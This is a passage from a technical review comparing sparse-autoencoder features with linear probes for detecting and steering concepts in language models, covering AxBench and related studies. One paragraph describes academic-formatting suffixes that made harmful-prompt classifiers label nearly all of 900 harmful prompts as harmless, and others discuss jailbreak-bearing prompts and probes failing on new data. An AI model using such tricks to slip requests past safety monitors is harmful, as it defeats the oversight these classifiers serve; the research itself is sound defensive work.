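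## Do sparse-autoencoder features detect known concepts as well as a probe?

SAE features are worse than probes at detecting most of the labelled concepts researchers have tried. The gap is often small and depends a good deal on how much work went into the probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the widest test, on 113 datasets. Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it contains the phrase "living room", whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets average 1,945 examples. The replication on Llama-3.1-8B uses layer 16 and one SAE from another public collection, Llama Scope.

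### From latents to a classifier

An SAE with 131,000 latents gives a classifier far too many inputs for a thousand training examples, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues keep only $k$ of them. Let $\mu_i^{+}$ be the average value of latent $i$, at the last token, over the training texts that have the property, and $\mu_i^{-}$ its average over those that lack it. The $k$ latents with the largest gap $d_i$ become the classifier's inputs:

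$$d_i = \lvert \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-} \rvert.$$

Here the difference in means is used to choose the input latents, not to score the texts. The logistic regression on these latents penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the less useful weights to zero.

The formula compares raw averages, so it tends to rank latents with large values higher. For example, a latent that averages 10 on positive texts and 8 on negative ones, with a wide spread in both groups, ranks above a latent that is always 1 on positives and 0 on negatives, although the second is a perfect detector. This may have lowered the SAE probe's accuracy, but probably not by much, because Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind team, got similar results with a penalised regression that picks latents by their usefulness to the classifier.

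Kantamneni and colleagues first compared SAEs using up to 1,024 training examples to decide which to test further. Dictionary size made little difference. SAEs with more latents active at once did better, and so did probes that used more latents (a larger $k$). The second result was a poor sign, because SAE probes were supposed to benefit from using few inputs. The researchers kept three dictionary sizes (16,000, 131,000 and a million) and probed each with $k = 16$ and $k = 128$, which makes six SAE probes. They chose these using test scores, a slight leak that they acknowledge and that, if anything, helped the SAEs.

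### The quiver of arrows

Two of the five kinds of rival probe are linear. One is ordinary logistic regression, and the other is logistic regression on the few directions in which the activations vary most. The other three are nearest neighbours, which labels a text by its most similar training examples, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and a small neural network. Despite the extra flexibility of these three, plain logistic regression had the highest test score more often than any other method.

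To measure what SAEs add, Kantamneni and colleagues used the selection procedure described earlier, which they call the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner picks one method for each task by its validation score, first without SAE probes in her quiver and then with them. If $P$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the value of having SAEs is

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } P\cup S\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(\text{best of } P\big),$$

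where "best" means the highest AUROC on the held-back validation data.

The gain can be negative. If logistic regression scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.90, the practitioner with SAEs switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test. Six extra probes give her six more chances to make this mistake, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that this may put the SAEs at a disadvantage. So they also compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly on test scores, and the SAE probes still scored lower.

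### Five conditions

| Condition | What varied | How they compared the methods | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | The practitioner picks one on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight loss overall |
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Share of positives, from 5% to 95% | Quiver | No average gain at any ratio |
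| Label noise | Share of wrong training labels, from none to half | One SAE probe (16,000 latents, $k=128$) against logistic regression | No average gain at any level |
| Covariate shift | Test texts unlike the training texts, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

Kantamneni and colleagues expected the first result, because a dense probe easily finds a good direction when it has plenty of balanced data, and an SAE mostly loses information. They hoped SAEs would do better in the other four conditions. For the last two, label noise and covariate shift, they dropped the quiver because it relies on validation data that resemble the test data. Under label noise the validation labels are wrong too, and under covariate shift the validation texts come from a different distribution from the test texts.

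The practitioner picked an SAE probe on up to 40 datasets in some settings, partly because the rule broke ties in the SAE's favour, and several methods often reach a perfect validation score when there are only a handful of examples. In the Llama replication, which covered every condition except covariate shift, SAE probes did unusually well on a few datasets but again gave no average gain.

These averages look very different from the results in the earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels, where SAE probes won 27% of the time overall, 35% with fewer than 34 training examples, and on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong. The two write-ups conflict less than they seem to, because a count of wins can look encouraging while the average is flat. The earlier post notes that SAE probes' wins and losses were both largest at small sample sizes, so someone who knew in advance which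 datasets suit an SAE could gain by using SAE probes only on those. One possible sign is that a single latent can do the task alone, since the post found that SAE probes tend to do better in such cases. The quiver tested whether validation data could identify the datasets that suit an SAE, and on average it couldn't.

### The "living room" latent

Kantamneni and colleagues illustrate how a latent fails under covariate shift with the task of detecting whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". One latent in the 131,000-latent SAE seems well suited to this task, since its automatically generated description mentions living rooms and parlours in houses or apartments. On its own, the latent reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on English test sentences, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French.

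They then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. The earlier post describes the same failure in a latent for "control group", which was a perfect detector in English but did not activate on the Spanish, German and French translations. Kantamneni and Engels blamed this on Google having trained the SAEs on mostly English text.

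The SAE probe might also have done worse in French because it relied on irrelevant latents that happened to correlate with the label in English. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top eight latents for each of three tasks, asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank them by relevance, and dropped the low-ranked ones. In the "living room" task, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the French prompts by 0.024. The same pruning raised the score by 0.052 on a second task, about whether a passage answers a question, and didn't help on the third. These gains are small next to the drop from English to French, so most of the drop came from the relevant latent itself, which detects the English phrase, while the label is about the phrase in any language. Logistic regression on the full activation generalized better to the translated prompts, so the activations do contain some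 information about the phrase that carries over between languages.

Of the eight latents, the one o1 ranked last, whose description mentions laboratory equipment, had the best score on French prompts, 0.648. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the description is poor or that the translated test set has some quirk, but they did not investigate.

Even in English, a latent that scores high on a concept can be detecting that concept, a related one, or something else. The best latent for spotting basketball players (AUROC 0.94) activates on basketball teams and terms. The best latent for fake news (0.97) activates on conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, which are plausible clues to fake news but not the same concept. The best latent for headlines from the Obama years (0.78) activates on strings of numbers.

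### The dispute over pooling

Anthropic researchers had reported a better result for SAEs a few months earlier, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024). They trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones, using an 18-layer model and then Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting. On synthetic prompts, classifiers built on SAE features did as well as those built on raw activations, or slightly better. On a set they labelled "human", raw activations did slightly better.

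Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the Anthropic team's. First, the Anthropic team tested a single task, which may have been one of the few that suit SAEs. Second, it used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value over all the tokens of the prompt, so that a concept counts wherever it occurs in the text. The team also max-pooled its baseline, taking the highest value of each activation entry, but this affects the two methods differently because a latent stands for something on its own and an activation entry usually doesn't.

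Taking each activation entry's maximum across tokens before computing a concept's strength can hide the concept. Suppose the strength is the first entry minus the second, and a text has two tokens with activations $(3, 3)$ and $(2, 0)$. The concept's strength is 0 at the first token and 2 at the second. A latent that computes the difference at each token and then takes the maximum gives 2. Taking each entry's maximum first gives $(3, 3)$, where the difference is 0, so the concept is missed.

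Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that could learn where to look. It has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$. With $h_t$ for the activation at token $t$, its score for a text is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(h_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{h_s\cdot q}}.$$

The vector $v$ acts as an ordinary probe at each token, and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. This is called attention pooling, after the mechanism language models use to weigh earlier tokens.

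Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probes could max-pool and the baseline could still read only the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6%. They won on only 8.7% when the baseline had attention pooling and both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues report 60 datasets for this experiment in their text but list 46 in their results table, and the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 out of 46.

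The scores in that table suggest that the remaining wins were slim. On the eight datasets where the best SAE probe beat every baseline, its lead was 0.011 or less. The attention probe sometimes won by much more. On a task about whether a New York place is in Manhattan, the best SAE probe scored 0.805, which beat logistic regression on the last token (0.780) but not the attention probe (0.872).

The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% came largely from improving the probes, while the SAEs stayed the same. A claim that SAE features beat a probe is therefore weak if little effort went into the probe, and Kantamneni and colleagues call for equal effort on both methods. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, but they hadn't tried it.

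One Anthropic result still stands out. On prompts the team had translated into several languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits), the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. This is the opposite of what happened with "living room" in French. The SAE's training text may be part of the reason. It was 90% biology, and Bricken and colleagues found that extra biology text improved the feature classifier on every test set except the "human" one. Their classifier could also use many features at once, so it didn't depend on one latent working in every language. But this is a single dataset, and as Kantamneni and Engels point out, the post gives no margins of error.

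### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

In the DeepMind comparison, Smith and colleagues gave SAEs some of the advantages they had lacked in the Kantamneni study by retraining them on chat data and trying several ways of pooling over tokens. Pooling helped only a little, and they think this is because the model had already gathered its information about the request at the end of the user's message.

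The 4,046 training prompts were harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts contained harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as counting the words in it. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that did not appear in training.

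The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. A probe on about five or more latents nearly matched the dense probe, but its performance dropped more on the unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of the activation $h$, which helps with Marks's objection, from the previous section, that even a perfect SAE might lose here. This probe can use every direction in the reconstruction, so the limit on the number of latents can't explain a loss. It trailed the ordinary probe by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. If these are differences in AUROC, like the post's other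 scores, then on unfamiliar prompts the ordinary probe scored 0.999 and the probe on the reconstruction about 0.95. The second probe would then have ranked roughly one pair in twenty in the wrong order, instead of one in a thousand. Marks may be right about a perfect SAE, but this SAE lost information that the dense probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can also contain useful information. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on that leftover alone, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the raw activations. They did not investigate why, but they suggest that their SAEs underestimated how strongly each feature was present, which would leave a little of every feature in the leftover. Adding the leftover back to the features closed the gap in the cases where the features had done worse.

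A dense probe doesn't always transfer as well as it did for DeepMind. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. Their accuracy was above 98% on prompts like those in training but dropped by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, in some cases to almost zero. DeepMind's probe may have done better because the team had removed formatting differences from its data and trained on deliberately confusing examples. DeepMind's result shows that the dense probe beat the SAE probe on this particular shift after careful data preparation, but it doesn't establish that dense probes reliably detect harmful intent in general.

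### Studies in which SAE features win

The main positive result of 2025 comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They took ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs for models of two and nine billion parameters, pooled the latents over the text, and set each one to 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression on all the latents. On safety-related tasks, this did better than their baselines, a linear probe on the last token's activation and a classifier on word counts weighted towards rare words.

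The SAE classifier could use every token, while the probe could use only one. The word-count classifier also covered the whole text but couldn't access the model's internals. Kantamneni and colleagues make the same criticism of the baseline. When they added the threshold step to their own pooled SAE probes, the scores got worse. Their test wasn't an exact repeat, because they kept 128 latents and Gallifant and colleagues kept all of them.

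Pooling alone is too simple an explanation for the disagreement. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that Kantamneni and colleagues also tried pooled features, and that the studies differ in their choice of features, classifier and baseline. It adds a third study, by Bail and colleagues (2025), which fitted its sparse representations to the classification task and read them from different places in different kinds of model. Fitting a representation to the task gives it some of the benefit that a probe gets from labels, so a good score in that study is weak evidence about the ready-made dictionaries used in the other two. The survey concludes that the positive and negative results can both be right.

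Results can also be mixed within a single study. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. On data like that used for training, the best SAE features had an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. On one of the unfamiliar datasets, a few of the top features matched the probe. On another, about celebrities, both the features and the probe did much worse than on the other datasets. A match like this is weaker evidence than it seems unless the features were chosen without the test data, because the top few out of thousands can score well largely by chance.

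SAE features compare better with probes when the labels are bad. On a grammar dataset with many doubtful labels, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single latent beat logistic regression on the sentences that were probably mislabelled. A single latent has little capacity to learn the labelling mistakes. This advantage depends on the dictionary already having a latent close to the right concept.

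### What a loss says about the features

These results favour the probe for anyone who has labels. They also show two faults in current SAEs: some latents are narrower than the concept a person would name, as with "living room", and the reconstruction drops information that matters on unfamiliar data.

It is harder to tell whether better SAEs would fix this. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt that steady improvements in SAE training will close the gap, though it is weaker evidence about future designs built specifically to detect concepts.

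Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on small models that play board games, where researchers know which features to expect. Until someone does, we can't tell whether an SAE loses to an ordinary probe because its dictionary is bad or because no dictionary would make the task easier. Smith and colleagues are similarly unsure about their own result, partly because they doubt that the model has a single concept of harmful intent. They also realised that an SAE might represent a misleading clue as cleanly as a real one, in which case there was little reason to expect a sparse probe to rely on the real one.

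Features that detect a concept less well than a probe may still be useful for inspecting a detector. The best example is in the Anthropic post, where features revealed a weakness in a raw-activation probe that was hard to find from the probe's own weights. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their feature classifier treated requests for academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. They wrote three suffixes in that style, asking for things like an abstract and a word count, and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier labeled almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless, and the probe made the same mistake. When they looked for weak points using the probe's largest weights, they found phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which didn't fool either classifier very often.

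A better search of the probe might also have found the shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar one by running a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. But a single probe combines everything it has learned into one direction, so this method is good at finding the probe's strongest clue and may miss the second or third.

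## Does the direction that best detects a concept also steer the model?

A detector only has to rank texts, so it can use any entry of the activation that helps, including entries that the concept does not affect. A steering vector changes the activation, and every later layer then works with the changed values. The best direction for detection can therefore differ from the best direction for steering. On AxBench, the benchmark that compares the most methods on both tasks, the linear probe comes second at detection and almost last at steering.

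### Why the best detector can point away from the concept

In the first section's toy activation, the two entries had identical noise and the concept added 1 to the first. Suppose that each entry also has a little noise of its own. The concept's effect $\Delta$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the noise are then

$$\Delta=(1,0),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&1\\1&1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry has a variance of 1.1, of which 1 comes from the shared noise and 0.1 from its own. If the noise is normal and the same with or without the concept, the best weights for a linear detector are

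$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\Delta=\frac{1}{0.21}(1.1,\,-1)\approx(5.24,\,-4.76).$$

Any direction $u$ has a detection score of

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,u^{\top}\Sigma u}}\right),$$

which is 0.95 for the best detector and 0.75 for the difference in means, $(1,0)$. Yet the better detector has a cosine similarity of only 0.74 with the direction in which the concept moves the activation, an angle of about 42 degrees. As before, the negative weight on the second entry cancels the shared noise.

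Steering along the probe's direction to raise the first entry by 1 requires adding $(1,-0.91)$, which also lowers the second entry by 0.91. The concept itself leaves the second entry unchanged. This combination is also unusual because the shared noise normally moves the two entries together. Measured against the spread of the noise, as $\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$ for a push $v$, this push is 4.3 standard deviations long, while the concept's own push of $(1,0)$ is 2.3. The later layers therefore receive an activation well outside their usual range.

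Brain researchers encountered this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes forward models, which describe how a brain process produces the measurements, from backward models, which work from the measurements back to the process. A classifier is a backward model. In one of the paper's examples, only the first of two measurement channels differs on average between two conditions, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the second 0.04, while their weighted sum reaches 0.92. Such weights are fine for a device that only has to read a patient's brain state, but a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

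Haufe and colleagues also give a way to turn a linear detector into a description of the signal: multiply its weights by the covariance of all the data, both classes together. In the toy example, with half the texts positive, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.35&1\\1&1.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5.24\\-4.76\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.31\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which points exactly along the concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write out the general case. For the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the conversion always returns a multiple of the difference in means, so anyone who still has the labelled examples can skip it and subtract the averages.

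Each SAE latent already has an encoder direction for detecting a concept and a separate decoder direction for steering the model. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the neuroimaging paper as their reason for treating the decoder direction as the representation of the concept.

This argument shows how the concept appears in the data, but steering also depends on how the rest of the model responds. Guo and colleagues measure the effect of steering along a latent as a slope. They compare the output after adding a small step in the latent's decoder direction with the output after subtracting the same step, then divide the difference by the distance between the two points. For small steps, the slope is the dot product of the step's direction with the output's gradient. If the later layers of the toy model read only the first entry, a unit step has an effect of 1 along the concept and 0.74 along the probe.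 If they instead cancel the shared noise with the same weights as the probe, the effect is 5.24 along the concept and 7.08 along the probe. Only an experiment on a real model can show which case is closer to the truth.

### AxBench: the same methods on both jobs

Wu and colleagues ran that experiment for 500 concepts on the chat-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain each concept and judged the steered answers.

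For steering, they drew ten everyday instructions per concept and generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 strengths. They chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. As comparisons from outside interpretability, they tried a prompt written by GPT-4o-mini that tells the model to bring in the concept, and several kinds of fine-tuning, including LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. For detection, the prompting baseline simply asks GPT-4o-mini how far the concept is present in a text. These are the averages over the four layers, with the bag-of-words classifier, which sees only word counts, included for detection:

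| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | – |
| Vector trained to make example answers more probable | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
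| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The probe and the difference in means are statistically indistinguishable as detectors, but the difference in means scores more than twice as high at steering. Both steering scores are low. An answer scores 0 overall if it gets a zero on any criterion and at least 1 otherwise, so the probe's average of 0.098 means that at most about one in ten of its steered answers avoided a zero. For the difference in means, it is at most about one in four.

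The detection test is probably easier than it looks. A classifier that uses only word counts reached 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in machine-written text. One possible source of bias is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts while the Gemma model being tested wrote the negative ones, so a supervised detector could partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart. The test set includes some negatives by GPT-4o-mini, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Small gaps among the top detection scores therefore mean little, but the gap between the probe and the best steering methods is far too large for these biases to explain.

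ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains a single vector $w$ to both detect and steer. To detect a concept, it computes $h\cdot w$ at every token and sets negative values to zero. To steer, it adds $w$ back to the activations, scaled by the average of the $k$ largest readings. Training rewards $w$ for making answers that contain the concept more probable, and a penalty pushes the remaining readings toward zero. The resulting direction detects about as well as the probe, and its steering score is more than five times higher. So the two jobs don't have to conflict in a space of a few thousand dimensions, but nothing in the usual training of a probe favors a direction that is good at both. Training for steering alone didn't work either (0.026 in the table).

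The probe's low steering score may be partly due to how Wu and colleagues set the steering strengths. They multiplied each strength factor by the largest reading along the direction in the detection data. A good detector has little noise along its direction, so its largest reading tends to be small. In the toy example, with the negative texts centred on zero, a positive text three standard deviations above its class average reads 1.7 along the probe's unit vector and 4.1 along the difference in means. The same factor would then push the model less than half as hard along the probe. The 14 factors may have made up for this difference, but a fairer comparison would match the directions on some measure of how much they disturb the model.

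### Directions between the probe and the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker designed such a comparison. They don't compare just two directions, but follow a continuous path from one to the other:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta.$$

When $\lambda$ is close to zero, $w_\lambda$ is close to the best detector, and as $\lambda$ grows it turns towards the difference in means. In the toy example, setting $\lambda$ to 1.1, the average variance per entry, gives a direction proportional to $(2.2,-1)$. Its AUROC is 0.86 and its cosine with the concept is 0.91, both between the values for the best detector and the difference in means.

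Sadeghi and Becker tested the path on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. To compare the directions as steering vectors, they set the strength of each so that all had the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities after neutral sentences. This kept any direction from scoring better simply by disturbing the model more, at least on neutral text. They acknowledge that directions matched this way may still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

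In all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probing directions were. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a sweep over ten depths. That count may overstate how often the two clearly separate, because the rule fixed beforehand was whether the best steering directions lie "at or beyond" the best probing ones on the way to the difference in means, so a tie would count as agreement. The pattern also held when probing and steering used the same texts, and when steering rotated activations instead of adding to them, in the cases where the side effect could be matched.

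The best direction for steering is less certain. For sentiment, a direction partway along the path steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. This advantage shrank or disappeared with matched texts, and it varied with the layer and the method of intervention. For a third concept, whether the model has a correct answer within reach, the probing and steering directions were less clearly separate. The study covers only two or three concepts and computes its probes from a formula, so a logistic regression fitted to a few hundred examples could find a different direction. Even so, the result agrees with AxBench, which used different models, concepts and ways of setting the steering strength.

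Detection also survives changes to a direction better than steering does. Wu and colleagues trained a linear map to transfer ReFT-r1 vectors between two Gemma models. From the 2B to the 9B model, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.966 to 0.974, while the steering score fell from 0.630 to 0.541. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance when moved between models. The difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the study's own thresholds. A direction can therefore be somewhat wrong and still score very well on detection, which is another reason to test steering directly instead of inferring it from a probe's score.

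A probe also can't grade its own steering. Adding $\alpha w$ to an activation changes the probe's weighted sum from $w\cdot h$ to

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha w)=w\cdot h+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ will always convince the probe that the concept is present, whatever the model goes on to write. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control of this kind. Its method picks the strength at each layer to drive the probe's probability to about 0.9999, or to 0.0001 when steering away from the concept. The typical strength was modest, with medians between about 4 and 12, but some cases needed up to 249. The paper warns that success on the probe's own scale doesn't guarantee good text and adds a separate evaluation by a language model, which is where the evidence about steering has to come from.

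*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a more useful way to check in advance whether steering will work. It measures how well a concept lines up with the model's output stage, where a matrix called the unembedding turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Steering adds a direction $d$ to the activation, and if the output stage is roughly linear, the effect depends only on how that stage transforms $d$. Across 24 families of concepts, this measure predicted the results of steering with the difference in means. The continent concept reached 0.70 on the measure, and steering raised the target probability by 0.77 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts about odd and even numbers stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. The difference in means also fails when a concept is present in the activation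 in a form that the output stage doesn't decode linearly, which the paper calls the "crystallization gap". So the difference in means is a better steering direction than the probe, but it doesn't always work.

### Whom the AxBench concept list favours

AxBench takes its 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions of SAE latents. GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini wrote most of these descriptions for the Gemma Scope SAEs. Choosing concepts this way favours the SAEs in one respect, because every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. AxBench therefore never tests the SAEs on a concept they missed entirely.

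In other respects the list works against the SAEs. Each description is a guess about what a latent detects, and the supervised methods train on texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from that description. If the description is wrong, the supervised methods still learn the described concept, but the SAE is scored on a concept its latent doesn't represent. The detection scores suggest that this happened often, since choosing a latent with labelled examples, instead of using the one that came with the description, raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues say that the descriptions lean towards individual words and miss higher-level ideas, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor results. On Gemma-2-2B, they also had to apply SAEs trained on the base model to the chat-tuned one.

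Bad descriptions are a less likely explanation for the steering gap, because the latent with the better detection score steered slightly worse (0.157 against 0.165). Wu and colleagues conclude that better classification "does not directly lead to better steering", which was also true of the probe. The next question is whether there is a better way to choose a latent for steering.

### Choosing latents by what they write

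Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, divide SAE latents into input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which have an effect on the model's writing that a person can recognise. They score every latent for both roles and find that few score high on both. Removing latents with low output scores improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three, enough to compete with supervised methods. This is a good explanation of the AxBench result, because a researcher who picks the latent with the best detection score will usually get an input feature, and most input features steer poorly.

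*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that, across several steering methods and tasks, selecting the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour did not give the best steering. An SAE can also split one concept among several latents, so the top-ranked latents may not cover all of it. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about as well as one another, and the paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. A probe's direction can therefore help select SAE latents for steering, even though the probe's own weights make a poor steering vector.

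Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench directly, and they do choose latents by detection. They start from posts on eleven forums of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and treat each latent as a probe with a single input. The first section described the basic step: predict the tag if the latent is active on more than some fraction of the post's tokens. They score every pair of latent and tag with a version of F1, a standard measure that combines how many of the predicted posts have the tag with how many of the tagged posts the latent finds:

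$$\mathrm{F1}^{c}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+c\,\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}},\qquad c=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the latent is active, FN the number of tagged posts on which it is inactive, and FP the number of untagged posts on which it is active. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. If 1% of posts have the tag, $c$ is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative.

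This changes which latents score highest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag. One latent is active on 60 of those 100 but also on 20 other posts, and a second is active on only 40 of them but on just 2 others. Ordinary F1 ($c=1$) is higher for the first latent (0.67 to 0.56), while the calibrated version is higher for the second (0.50 to 0.33). The penalty also raises the cut-off, so a latent only counts when it is active through much of a post, as it would be for the post's main topic.

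Jørgensen and Hansen then drop tags that occur on fewer than 50 posts and latents whose output score, a measure from Arad and colleagues, is below 0.001. They keep the 50 best remaining pairs of tag and latent. For each pair, they steer Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by fixing the latent at a constant value on every token. They test 20 instructions and 20 strengths per pair and choose the strength by cross-validation. They tune the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and use layer 17 and the other four forums to check for overfitting.

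On several forums, the SAE latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though Jørgensen and Hansen show their scores only in a chart and state no averages. The LoRA scores they use as a reference were 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs in AxBench. Prompting still did better. To check their setup, they steered with 100 randomly chosen latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results largely consistent with AxBench's, so the improvement must come from the choice of latents and labels.

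Two other explanations can also be ruled out. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all latents, which would have put SAEs at a disadvantage, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. The intervention method isn't the reason either. When Wu and colleagues fixed a latent's value instead of adding its direction, the SAE's average score roughly halved, from 0.165 to 0.088.

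A more serious problem is that Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run the rival methods on their own concepts. AxBench drew its concepts at random from a list, and LoRA's 0.6 is an average over all of them. The new procedure keeps only the 50 pairs where a latent fits a tag best, and the tags are simple topics in one or two words. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than it had in AxBench, which suggests that they are easier to steer towards, so LoRA and the difference in means might have scored higher too. To show that SAEs beat these baselines, someone would have to train the baselines on the same posts and test them on the same 50 tags. The study does show that some SAE latents steer much better than the AxBench average, and that a person can find them with ordinary labelled text. However, the procedure worked on only one model family and failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

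Surprisingly, removing the output score from the Stack Exchange procedure made steering only modestly worse, so latents chosen by detection alone already steered fairly well. That seems to contradict AxBench, where selection by detection didn't help, and the finding that input and output features rarely coincide. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that the detection tests differ. AxBench scored a latent by its highest value in a synthetic text, so a latent that reacts to one telltale word could score highest. The Stack Exchange procedure favors a latent that stays active through much of a real post and is rarely active elsewhere. Such a latent is more likely to represent a topic, and adding a topic to every token is closer to what steering requires. This explanation would also fit the improvement that Jørgensen and Hansen saw when they kept the Neuronpedia descriptions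 and changed only which latents they used.

The GPT judge adds some uncertainty to all these scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the target topic but received a zero for topic match. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would rate some answers more generously, but it gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

### Which direction is a fair standard

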